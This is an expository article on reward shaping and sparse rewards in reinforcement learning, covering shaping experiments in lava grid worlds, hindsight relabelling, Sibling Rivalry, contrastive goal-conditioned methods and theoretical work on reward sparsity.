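Over a whole episode, this bonus gives no advantage. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only reaching the goal also earns the task's own reward. But an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so it has little experience of that difference.

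PPO makes the large immediate reward matter. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the critic predicted. If the critic knew the shaped values V − Φ exactly, its error for a step would be

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

If the critic had already learned the values and the potentials, the potentials would cancel and shaping would have no effect on learning. Early in training, it has learned neither. If its predictions are near zero, a reward of 0.5 for entering lava is much higher than predicted.

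Khabibullaev and Dandekar recorded how many episodes ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | Goal reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.225 | 0.533 | 0.289 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 0.582 | 0.430 |

These comparisons were not preregistered, but the increase under the straight-line potential was large with both views. With the smaller view it was 0.39 (interval 0.30 to 0.48).

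The straight-line potential caused more deaths than the shortest-path one, and a likely cause is the direction of the rewards outside the lava. The straight-line potential draws the agent toward the part of the lava nearest the goal and gives it no reason to leave, while the shortest-path potential leads it to the opening. The size of the lava bonus does not explain the difference. In the example above, where the agent has to walk back up to the opening, a step into lava earns 0.53 under the straight-line potential and 1 under the shortest-path potential.

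The researchers also tried to make the lava less attractive by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to it. The death rate was 0.563, no better than before, and learning was no faster. This is probably because the agent loses about 0.118 when it enters such a cell but gains 0.118 more than before by stepping from there into lava. The lower potential also makes approaching the opening less attractive, because the opening has lava beside it.

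Early deaths only waste training time for a simulated agent, but a robot that learns in the real world could be damaged long before the guarantee about its final policy applies.

### Twenty runs that never learned

As a control, the researchers rewarded every gain in the straight-line potential and ignored every loss, as the bicycle bonus did. No agent learned either task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents looped in almost every test episode.

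The shortest loop takes six actions: a step forward, two turns, a step back and two more turns. It earns up to 0.118 per round, for a discounted total of about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or 2.0, while reaching the goal gives a reward of less than 1. A full episode of this loop would earn about 6.4 without discounting, but the agents collected 11.0 to 11.5, so they probably found longer loops that use fewer steps for turning.

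Most runs learned with exact potential-based shaping and the same distances. This control shows that the one-sided bonus, rather than the straight-line distance, caused the complete failure.

### Loops that the theorem does not explain

The three runs that failed with the shortest-path potential also looped. They were on SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, and almost every training episode in them ran out of time. In that setting, the other seven shortest-path runs scored between 0.94 and 1.00, and all ten runs with the goal reward alone learned.

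The small reward for standing far away was an obvious possible cause of the failed runs. In those runs, episodes that timed out earned undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal earned 2.11 to 2.14. PPO discounts rewards, so the higher totals alone do not make looping the better policy, but they could still have interfered with learning.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. The table gives the shaping rewards for a shortest path of 12 steps. The table also includes lava for comparison, although the experiment had only walls.

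| Event | Original potential, −b/B | Shifted potential, 1 − b/B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on the spot at the start | +0.01 | 0 |
| Turning on the spot halfway | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Step forward from halfway | +0.088 | +0.078 |
| Step into lava from halfway | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Last step into the goal | +0.083 | −0.917 |

Shifting the potential did not stop the looping. Two of ten runs never learned, and the overall score was about the same as with the original potential (difference −0.04, interval −0.38 to 0.31) and 0.32 lower than with the goal reward alone (interval 0.12 to 0.55). In the eight runs that learned, episodes that timed out now received less total shaping reward than successful ones, yet the trained agents looped about as often as before. The reward for standing far away therefore cannot fully explain the looping.

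The shifted potential also created a new problem at the goal. An agent that arrives after 30 steps earns about 0.917 from the task, but the shaping subtracts the same amount on the last step. A slower agent receives a net penalty for entering the goal, and early in training most arrivals are probably slow. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs still succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with three under the original potential. Müller and Kudenko kept the potential below the goal reward in their 2026 work with vision-language models to avoid this problem. Here the potential reached 0.917, which left almost no margin.

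The cause of the loops is unknown. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ because the potential depends on a position that it cannot infer from a small view. The program also rescales rewards, which disturbs the cancellation of the potentials and may have contributed to the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation.

Ten runs per condition are too few to measure precisely how often an occasional failure happens. The researchers present the experiment with the shifted potential as exploratory. They also used only two small grids and one set of PPO settings, without tuning separately for each reward. The settings included no bonus for varied actions, which may have made loops harder to escape.

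The shortest-path potential is also limited because the program needs a complete map to calculate it. The researchers did not test whether the critic could use the same distances directly, or compare the potential with Sibling Rivalry, a method that works without a map.

### When a shift helps

Shifting the potential can help when an agent's starting values do not suit its rewards. Müller and Kudenko derived a correction that amounts to adding W − Qᵢ to the potential Φ of every non-terminal state, where W = r/(1 − γ) is the value of wandering forever and Qᵢ is the agent's initial value estimate. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent then learns as if its values had started at W + Φ. The mouse in the maze learned well from starting values of this form.

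The correction was tested in a grid world with γ = 0.95, an accurate potential and starting values of −1, 0 or 1. When the agents were rewarded only at the goal, they needed a shift that matched the starting values to reach the best policy within 250,000 steps.

With a reward of −1 per step and starting values of 0, the correct shift was −20. With this shift, runs either converged very quickly or did not converge at all. The researchers stopped episodes after 250 steps and treated the last state as terminal, so an agent received a reward of roughly 20 wherever it was when time ran out. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had stopped.

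Experiments with neural networks show how much it matters whether a terminal state means success or failure. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Agents did well when the potential was unchanged or shifted upward, but almost completely failed when it was shifted downward. At γ = 0.99, lowering the potential by 100 gives the agent a reward of about 100 for letting the pole fall. Keeping the pole upright is still the better policy over a long episode, but the agent has to learn this despite the very large immediate reward for failure.

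In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car earns −1 per step until it reaches a hilltop, the same downward shift of 100 gave the best results. Apart from running out of time, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, so a large reward for ending it encourages the right behaviour. In LavaCrossing, an episode can end at the goal or in the lava. A single shift changes the reward for the last step into either by the same amount, so it cannot make the lava less attractive without also reducing the reward for entering the goal.

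### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

A designer with neither a map nor a good measure of distance can base the potential on the agent's own value estimates. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets Φ = ηV, where V is the agent's current estimate of a state's value and η is a constant. The potential therefore changes whenever the estimate does.

For a table of values, they prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The estimates then settle at 1/(1 + η) of the true values, and the potential makes up the rest. With η = 2, for example, the estimates would be a third of the true values and the potential two thirds, and the action gaps would stay the same. At γ = 0.99, however, the proof covers positive values of η only up to about 0.005.

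Much larger values worked better in practice. The researchers trained a standard deep Q-network on 40 Atari games with six positive values of η, and a value of about 2 gave the best overall results. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. These counts somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best of six settings after seeing scores from only five runs each.

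It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for the simplest form of value learning, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. With η = 2, this triples the learning rate and cuts the rewards to a third. The equivalence is not exact for the deep network, but some of the gain could come from these changes to the learning rate and reward scale.

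Such a potential also creates a feedback loop, because the estimates influence the rewards that train them. Bahrpeyma suggests guarding against this by calculating the potential from the target network, a copy of the value network that updates more slowly. But the faster-changing network worked much better in the Atari experiments, so a slower potential may be steadier but no more useful.

Unlike the shortest-path potential, the agent's own estimates contain no outside information about the route. In LavaCrossing, an agent that has never found the opening has no experience that would raise its estimate of the opening's value. A potential based on these estimates could help only after the agent had found a way through and begun to learn from it.

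## Robot arms and mazes: distance rewards against relabelled goals

Hindsight Experience Replay (2017) lets an agent that has never reached its goal learn from failed episodes by treating the place where the agent ended up as if it had been the goal. Sibling Rivalry (2019) rewards closeness to the real goal but steers the agent away from places where its other attempts ended. Both methods address a fault in plain distance rewards.

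### Why a small final distance can be a trap

Suppose an agent receives a single reward at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 if the agent is within a small tolerance of the goal and −d otherwise, where d is the remaining distance. The best policy still goes to the goal, and because the agent cannot collect this reward repeatedly, it, unlike the mouse, gains nothing from loops or from waiting in a dead end.

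The problem arises during learning, because PPO and similar methods reinforce only actions that turn out better than expected. If every small change in behaviour leaves the agent farther from the goal, the policy stops improving and is stuck at a local optimum.

A U-shaped maze, similar to the folded corridor in the first section, has two parallel corridors, 10 units long and 4 units apart, joined at the bottom. The agent starts at the top of the left corridor, and the goal is at the top of the right one. The goal is 24 units away along the corridors but only 4 in a straight line. An agent that presses against the wall at the start scores −4, while one that gets halfway scores about −10. The agent has to cover 20 of the 24 units before its score returns to −4.

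A robot arm can get stuck in the same way even without walls. Suppose the reward is the negative squared distance between a box and a target 10 cm away. An untrained arm that knocks the box 5 cm in a random direction raises the average squared distance from 100 to 125 cm². An arm that hovers beside the box without touching it therefore scores better than one still learning to push.

### Relabelling a failed push

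*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) avoided distance rewards and trained a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the desired goal as an input and so can pursue many different goals. The agent receives −1 for every step on which the object is away from its target and 0 when it is there. Until the first success, every action earns −1, so all value estimates drift toward −50, the value of receiving −1 forever at the paper's discount factor of 0.98, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

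Suppose the agent tries to send a puck to a mark 30 cm away, with a tolerance of 7 cm, but the puck stops after 20 cm. The program stores each step of this attempt with its original goal and reward. It then stores the same steps again with the goal changed to the point where the puck stopped and the rewards recalculated.

| Step | Puck's position after the step | Reward for the goal at 30 cm | Reward for the goal at 20 cm |
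|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 20 cm | −1 | 0 |

The learner trains on a random mixture of both versions. The second version is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the puck responds to them. The learning method must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, as Q-learning can.

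The relabelled attempt shows the agent how to send a puck 20 cm. Since the network takes the goal as an input, it can combine many such attempts to estimate how to reach 30 cm, even if no puck has landed there yet. As the agent improves, it moves the puck farther, so the substitute goals get harder without the designer having to plan it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to match a target pattern. A deep Q-network solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Fifty bits have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, so no exploration method could have visited a meaningful share of them.

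### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air (pick-and-place). The arm learned with DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous movements. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly.

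The choice of substitute goal mattered most in the sliding task, where only goals the agent had reached later in the same episode gave near-perfect results. Four or eight of them per step worked best. Relabelling also helped when the designer cared about just one goal, though the agent learned faster if it practised with several. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials. After the researchers retrained it with small random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

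In pick-and-place, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper to help the agent learn. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these starts, and relabelling alone then always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the agent could learn without them if some targets were on the table, where it could succeed by pushing the box.

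They also replaced the goal reward with

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ,

where g is the target and s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step. With λ = 0 the formula rewards closeness, and with λ = 1 it rewards progress. No version solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Limiting the largest penalties did not help, nor did a reward for moving the gripper toward the object. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

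The experiment did not test potential-based shaping, because the distance formula replaced the goal reward instead of supplementing it. A year later, the same group published a revised set of tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018). This time DDPG with relabelling could also learn from dense rewards, though it still did best with the goal reward. Without relabelling, DDPG usually learned more easily from the dense reward.

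Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons why the goal reward works better with relabelling. The learner only has to predict success or failure, rather than a complicated function of positions and rotations. A distance reward also favours moving the object straight toward the target, even though it may be better to get a proper grip first.

Relabelling can work without a measure of closeness. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a robot from camera images and rewarded it only if its view matched the goal image exactly. Two camera images almost never match, so without relabelling the robot would almost never receive a reward. In 45% of the training samples, the program replaced the goal with the next image, which guaranteed a reward. The robot learned tasks such as pushing a rope into a given shape about as well as a robot whose rewards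 were based on true positions.

Lin and colleagues also added random errors to the rewards in a simple reaching task. The agent tolerated missing a large share of its rewards, but its performance fell sharply when it received rewards it had not earned. Distance rewards also give credit for states that are not the goal, which may partly explain why a rare but exact reward can work better.

### Where relabelling misleads

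Substitute goals are always places the agent has already been, so they bias the policy toward states near the start rather than states near the goal. In the U-shaped maze, an agent that spends its early episodes in the left corridor gets good at reaching places there. Whether this helps it reach the right corridor depends on how well its network generalises.

Relabelling can also distort value estimates when outcomes are random. Suppose a task has 100 states, and one action sends the agent to a random state, where it stays, so the action reaches any particular goal 1% of the time. If the agent takes this action 10,000 times, with the goals spread evenly, about 100 attempts aim at state 7 and one of them gets there. Relabelling adds the roughly 100 attempts that landed on state 7, all recorded as successes. The stored data then contain about 101 successes in 200 attempts at state 7, so the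 action seems to reach it half the time.

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that adding such an action to any finite task of this kind makes the learner overestimate the action's value. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose it every time. They also prove that the bias disappears if every action has a fixed outcome and every goal is reachable from every starting state, because repeating an action then always gives the same result and the relabelled attempts are consistent with the original ones. Many simulated robot tasks come close to meeting these conditions, and Plappert and colleagues had not noticed the problem in practice when they described a similar random action in 2018.

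One correction is to weight the relabelled samples differently so that lucky outcomes no longer look typical. Plappert and colleagues feared that this would make the updates too noisy, but *USHER* (2022) derives such weights and reports higher success rates in a range of tasks with random outcomes. Blier and Ollivier offer alternatives that avoid the bias altogether, but these are noisier than ordinary relabelling and less efficient when outcomes are fixed.

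### Two attempts that push each other away

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the final-distance reward and tried to make its traps unstable. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start with the same goal. Each of these two attempts, or siblings, treats the other's end point as an anti-goal, a place to avoid. If an attempt ends in state s, its reward is

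r′ = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and otherwise min[0, d(s, ḡ) − d(s, g)],

where d is the distance, g the goal, ḡ the anti-goal and δ the tolerance. Ending far from the sibling offsets the penalty for ending far from the goal, but only success earns a positive reward.

The table returns to the U-shaped maze and assumes that one sibling stayed at the start, pressed against the wall.

| Where the other sibling ends | Distance to goal | Distance to sibling | Final-distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
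|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 units down the left corridor | 5 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Bottom left corner | 10.8 | 10 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Bottom right corner | 10 | 10.8 | −10 | 0 |
| At the goal | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With the final-distance reward, an agent scores lower along most of the route than it would by staying at the start. With Sibling Rivalry, if the agent's sibling stays at the start, the agent scores higher the farther it walks toward the bottom right corner.

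The new reward alone does not stop the policy from being drawn to the wall. Both sibling attempts' rewards include the distance between their end points, so the attempt that ended closer to the goal never gets a lower reward than the other. Learning from both would still pull the policy somewhat back to the start. Sibling Rivalry therefore always learns from the farther attempt, but uses the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a distance ε of each other.

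Once the agent regularly reaches the right corridor, the reward has to draw it toward the goal again. If one sibling ends in the bottom right corner and the other ends 3 units above it, their rewards are −7 and −4. With ε = 5, the program learns from both attempts, and the policy moves up the corridor. With ε = 2, it discards the better attempt, which ended higher. But a large ε is a disadvantage early in training. If one sibling stays at the start and the other walks 3 units down the left corridor, the program keeps the attempt that stayed at the start when ε = 5 but discards it when ε = 2.

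When both siblings reliably reach the goal, each earns a reward of 1 regardless of the anti-goal, as it would with an ordinary goal reward.

### Mazes, bitmaps and blocks

Trott and colleagues compared the methods in two mazes, with five runs each. The first was a 10 × 10 maze for a moving point that could not see the walls. The second was a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in which one policy chose intermediate targets and another moved the legs. PPO never reached the goal in either maze with the final-distance reward, but reached it in all runs of both with Sibling Rivalry.

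In the point maze, DDPG with relabelling learned to reach the goal in one of five runs. In the ant maze, it found the goal in three of five runs but did not learn to reach it reliably in any of them. An agent that received a bonus for surprising experiences found the goal in one run in the point maze and two in the ant maze. The ant maze was particularly hard for relabelling because every goal lay at the far end. Trott and colleagues note that the task becomes considerably easier if the goals are spread throughout the maze, since the agent can then practise on nearby ones.

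They also tested a task without walls. The agent moved over a 13 × 13 grid of dark cells and had to copy a given pattern by switching the cell under it on or off. The distance was the number of cells that differed from the pattern. The agent never had to increase this distance to succeed, yet PPO with the final-distance reward made no progress, because it quickly learned not to switch any cells.

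If the pattern has 20 lit cells out of 169, switching a random cell is wrong 88% of the time and lowers the average final reward from −20 to −20.8. The distance reward therefore discourages the only action that can solve the task, as it did with the arm and the box. With Sibling Rivalry, an agent whose sibling switched nothing gets −20 if it also does nothing, but −19.8 on average if it switches one random cell. Agents trained this way learned the task. The program used both siblings every time, so the anti-goal alone was enough here.

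Relabelling also solved this task quickly. Every failed attempt produces some pattern, and treating that pattern as the goal teaches the agent how switching cells relates to the goal it is given. A standard deep Q-network learned more slowly, and only when it received the distance reward at every step. The bonus for surprising experiences did not help.

In a final test, the agent had to build structures of up to 34 blocks in the video game Minecraft. With the plain distance reward, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. With Sibling Rivalry, it learned to build most structures accurately. The researchers did not compare Sibling Rivalry with relabelling on this task.

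Sibling Rivalry still needs a distance that is informative in at least part of the environment. The shortest-path distance from the lava experiments would remove the trap in the U-shaped maze, but it requires a map. With straight-line distance, success depended on ε. In the point maze, the agent explored too much when ε was low, and when ε was high it ended up in the same corridor as it did with the plain distance reward. In the longest U-shaped mazes, only carefully chosen values of ε worked.

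The method also requires complete episodes and enough control over the task to repeat a goal. Repeating the exact start seems less important. When the siblings started from separately drawn points in the same region, the agent learned the point maze faster and the grid task about equally fast. Trott and colleagues caution that this might not hold where different starts lead to different traps.

### What researchers use now

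Recent work on online goal-reaching, in which the agent collects its own data as it learns, often uses contrastive reinforcement learning. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another does the same for a goal, ψ(g). The critic's score is the negative distance between the two lists:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.

For each stored step, the program picks a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, g⁺, and mixes it with states from other episodes. It then trains the networks to minimise

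−log [exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ)],

where the sum covers all the candidates. If the true later state scores −1 and three others score −3 each, the critic gives the true one a probability of 71%, and training pushes this figure up. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for its goal.

Relabelling still supplies the correct answers here, but the agent no longer needs a reward. Comparing with other episodes should also prevent the bias that random outcomes cause. After the random jump in the earlier example, state 7 is no more likely to follow than any other state, so the critic is not trained to give it a higher score.

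Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, compared this approach with older ones on eight simulated robot tasks and found that it had the highest success rate on most of them. Relabelling improved two standard off-policy methods, SAC and TD3, but not enough to match it, and PPO did poorly with only a goal reward.

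A learned distance can still have the same problem as straight-line distance, though. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, examined a critic's scores in a maze where an ant has to walk away from the goal before it can reach it. A network with 4 layers gave high scores to places near the start, apparently because they were close to the goal in a straight line through the wall. With 64 layers, the high scores followed the route through the maze. The ant's average time near the goal rose from 11 to 286 of 1,000 steps, and training time rose from 2 hours to about 11.

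The deep networks did better on eight of ten tasks than all the alternatives, including SAC and TD3 with relabelling. Those two methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers. But depth alone could not make up for poor exploration. A deep network that learned only from data a shallow one had collected did about as badly as the shallow one.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) combines a contrastive critic with PPO. The method matched or exceeded ordinary PPO with hand-written dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks. It did well when the agent chose from a fixed list of actions but fell behind in continuous control, where an older contrastive method based on SAC also did better.

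Osman and colleagues then tried seven plausible reward functions and seven ways of describing the goal on each of two tasks. The choice of reward changed the results far more than the choice of goal description did, even though some of the descriptions were very coarse. A designer who uses this method still has to specify a goal, but a rough description seems to do less harm than a poorly chosen reward.

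Distant goals remain difficult. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a contrastive critic to pick a previously visited state in the direction of the goal, and gives the policy only the direction toward that state. This improved most final results across nine environments but failed in one where an ant must push a ball to a target. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) also trains its critic online without external rewards.

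## A moving target: is the trouble a small goal or a late reward?

In the mazes and robot tasks above, only a few end points counted as success, and the agent often had no useful reward before the end of an episode. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate these two difficulties in a model simple enough to solve with equations. They call a small rewarded region spatial sparsity, and a reward that depends on a whole sequence of actions temporal sparsity. In their model, a small rewarded region can make learning exponentially slow, while a late reward does little harm. Other work shows that a late reward can be just as damaging when every step has to be right.

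### The pursuit task

The agent has to finish an episode in the same place as a target. At the start it observes some features, such as the target's velocity. It then commits to M velocities, one per time step, and observes nothing more until the end. Its end point is the sum of its movements. The return is

g(κ/2π)^(D/2) · exp(−κ · distance²/2) − effort,

where the distance is between the agent's end point and the target, D is the number of spatial dimensions, g sets the size of the reward, and the effort grows with the squares of the velocities. The reward has the same bell shape as the one around the mouse's cheese, but the agent receives it only once, so it gains nothing by lingering. It is high only within a distance of about 1/√κ of the target, so a large κ means a small rewarded region.

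The agent learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The agent adds random noise to its velocities, and after each episode REINFORCE shifts the average velocities toward the ones the agent tried, in proportion to the return. Vastola and Rajan assume very many, very small updates, so chance variation averages out and a differential equation describes the learning.

### Near the target and far from it

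In the simplest case, there are no features and the target always ends up in the same place. Exploration noise sometimes carries the agent to a target that its average path would miss, which makes the target effectively wider. The square of this effective width is 1/κ plus the variance the noise adds to the end point.

Let E be the squared distance from the agent's average end point to the target, measured in effective widths. If the effort is negligible and the noise is equal in all directions, E changes over training time τ as

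dE/dτ = −c · E · e^(−E/2),

where c is a constant for a given task and learning rate. When E is well below 1, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the error shrinks by the same fraction in every interval, which is fast. When E is large, the factor is close to 0, because the agent almost never hits the target and has almost nothing to learn from.

The time needed to reduce the error from E₀ to a small value E₁ is

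t = [Ei(E₀/2) − Ei(E₁/2)]/c.

Here Ei is the exponential integral, which is close to eˣ/x for large x. Far from the target, the learning time is therefore roughly 2e^(E₀/2)/(cE₀). Raising E₀ from 9 to 16 moves the starting point from three widths away to four. By this approximation, learning then takes about 19 times as long (e^3.5 × 9/16). The exact formula gives a factor of 14 to 16, depending on how close to the target the agent has to finish.

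The first row of the table has a starting distance of one width, which is the baseline for the others. Training stops when the agent is within a tenth of a width. A later paragraph explains the last column.

| Starting distance in widths | Strength of learning signal | Learning time | Learning time with matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
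| 4 | 0.0022 | 86 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 4,600 | 27 |

The distance in this formula is the gap between the target and the place where the current policy takes the agent, not the number of steps to the target. The best policy hits distant targets as well as near ones, but a training run of limited length may succeed only with targets close to where the agent was already going.

Even a small penalty on effort can stop learning. Suppose the target is four widths away in one dimension, the width and g are both 1, and moving a distance b incurs a penalty of 0.005b². Hitting the target earns about 0.40 and incurs a penalty of only 0.08, but the agent stops after moving just 0.07 widths, because there the incentive to save effort cancels the weak signal from the target. The robot arm that learned not to touch its box was stuck in a similar way.

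### More dimensions and more time steps

If the target is typically two widths away in each dimension, each added dimension adds 4 to E₀ and multiplies e^(E₀/2) by about 7.4, so learning time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some of the growth comes from the reward formula, because each dimension also lowers the reward's peak by a factor of 2.5 when the width is 1 and there is little noise. A designer could avoid this by keeping the peak at a fixed height, but the growth from the larger starting error would remain.

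The number of time steps does not appear in the formula, and in simulations with 500 random starts it made almost no difference. This result depends partly on how Vastola and Rajan set up the model. With M steps, each velocity has only 1/M of the influence on the end point, so they multiply the learning rate by M. Without this correction, learning would take M times as long, which is linear growth rather than exponential. They also choose the initial velocities so that the typical distance to the target stays the same for any number of steps. Finally, their updates contain no noise, which in practice makes it hard to tell from the return of a whole episode which actions helped.

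### Hitting first, straightening later

The late reward does have one visible effect on the agent's path. The reward depends only on where the agent ends up, so many sequences of velocities earn the same amount, and only the effort cost favors one over another. The agent first learns to hit the target by a crooked path, then evens out its velocities until it travels in a straight line at constant speed, which takes the least effort.

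Near the target, the error in the end point shrinks at a rate proportional to a + h, where a is the strength of the effort penalty and h that of the pull from the reward. Differences between the velocities shrink at a rate proportional to a alone. With h = 1 and a = 0.01, the end point settles about 100 times as fast as the path. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) reports that the end point is also learned before the path in an earlier model with a quadratic objective, so this order does not require a small rewarded region.

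Vastola and Rajan consider this delay mild because its length does not depend on the number of steps. But the path takes longer to straighten when the effort penalty is smaller, and with no penalty it would never straighten.

### Noise that matches the distance

The agent can avoid the exponential slowdown by exploring more widely when it is far from the target. Vastola and Rajan calculate how much noise gives the highest expected reward at each point in training. The best amount makes the effective width equal to the current distance, and it is zero once the agent is within the target's own width. Learning time then grows with the cube of the starting distance, as the table's last column shows. An agent that starts five widths away learns about 170 times as fast this way as it would with a fixed, narrow target.

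At two widths, however, the matched noise is slower, because it maximises the expected reward rather than the speed of learning. According to the model's equations, the end point moves fastest when the squared effective width is a third of the squared distance. It then moves about 1.9 times as fast as with the matched noise.

A more serious limitation is that all the noise must lie along the line to the target, so whoever sets the noise must already know the target's direction. If the noise had to be equal in all directions, learning time in D dimensions would grow as the distance to the power D + 2, even with the best noise width. In ten dimensions, doubling the distance would multiply the time by about 4,000 instead of 8.

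### An implicit curriculum

Vastola and Rajan found that varied conditions can have the effect of a curriculum without anyone designing one. If the target's end point depends on the velocity the agent observes at the start, and the agent responds to this velocity incorrectly, its misses vary between episodes and some attempts land on the target by luck.

When the average miss is large, training first makes the agent's response even less accurate, because this raises the chance of a hit. The response stops changing when the misses are spread about as widely as the average distance to the target, the same condition as for the matched noise. At an average distance of four widths, the signal that corrects the average end point is then about 28 times as strong as it would be with a correct response. As the average end point gets closer to the target, the response becomes more accurate too.

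This makes the task with a moving target easier than the one with a fixed target, even though there is more to learn. But the calculation assumes that effort is negligible and that conditions vary enough for the response to adapt far faster than the average end point. At the start, the signal for the response contains the same exponentially small factor, so if conditions vary only modestly, the agent could still wait a long time.

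Other curricula arise from tasks of different difficulty. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2023) turns one hard task into a family that also contains easier ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies such a curriculum in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model received a starting state and a list of moves to apply in order. It could already carry out a single move, but it had to learn which one came next. The reward was 1 for the correct final state and 0 otherwise.

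Huang and colleagues trained on a mixture of list lengths, each longer than the last by a fixed ratio. They proved that when the ratio was moderate, progress on one length soon made the next one learnable. When it was large, the reward for the next length stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. If the shortest lists have 10 moves and each length is double the last, the bound on the wait grows as the number of possible states to the power 0.67. With a very large ratio, the wait grows as the ninth power. When they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths, a smooth range of lengths likewise gave steady progress, while widely spaced lengths led to long stalls, some of which did not end during training.

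### When every step has to be right

In the pursuit task, the agent can make up for a slow start by moving faster later. Any sequence of velocities with the right sum hits the target, so adding steps does not make success rarer. In many other tasks, mistakes are harder to make up for. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a chain of states with a reward at the far end and proves that the learning signal can be exponentially small in the length of the chain. As *MADE* (2021) explains, the agent earns this reward only if it takes one particular action at every step, and learning can be exponentially slow even with the exact gradient.

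The row of 21 cells in which a wrong action sent the agent back to the start posed the same problem. With two actions to choose from, each additional step halves the share of action sequences that succeed. Lengthening the task therefore shrinks the rewarded region, so spatial and temporal sparsity are no longer distinct.

Huang and colleagues found the same barrier in their transformer. It learned short lists from the final reward alone, but for lists well beyond a critical length, the initial learning signal was exponentially small in the number of moves. The same network could learn longer lists when trained on the correct state after every move. Because the task had not changed, the lack of intermediate feedback must have blocked learning. But the correct state contains more information than a reward for each step would, so the comparison does not show how well step rewards alone would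 have worked.

These results describe particular learning methods. Research on how much data any method would need is more favourable to late rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider recorded episodes that show only the total reward. Their method estimates a reward for each step by choosing values whose sums match the recorded totals, then applies an ordinary learning algorithm. If the recordings cover the relevant states and actions well, the extra data needed grows only polynomially with episode length. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) puts the increase at one additional factor of the episode length.

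*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that collect their own data, again provided that a fixed collection of experience could cover what the possible policies do. But it also constructs a family of two-step tasks in which the number of episodes an agent needs depends heavily on whether it sees the reward for each step. If it does, the number grows roughly with the square of d, the dimension of the reward function. If it sees only the total, the number grows exponentially with d. Even a very short delay can therefore make learning exponentially harder when the total leaves out information that the separate rewards would provide.

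Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their result holds in every environment. Their agent cannot correct its course during an episode, because it observes nothing after the start. It also has separate adjustable parameters for each time step. A typical network uses the same parameters at every step, so an update meant for one action also changes the others.

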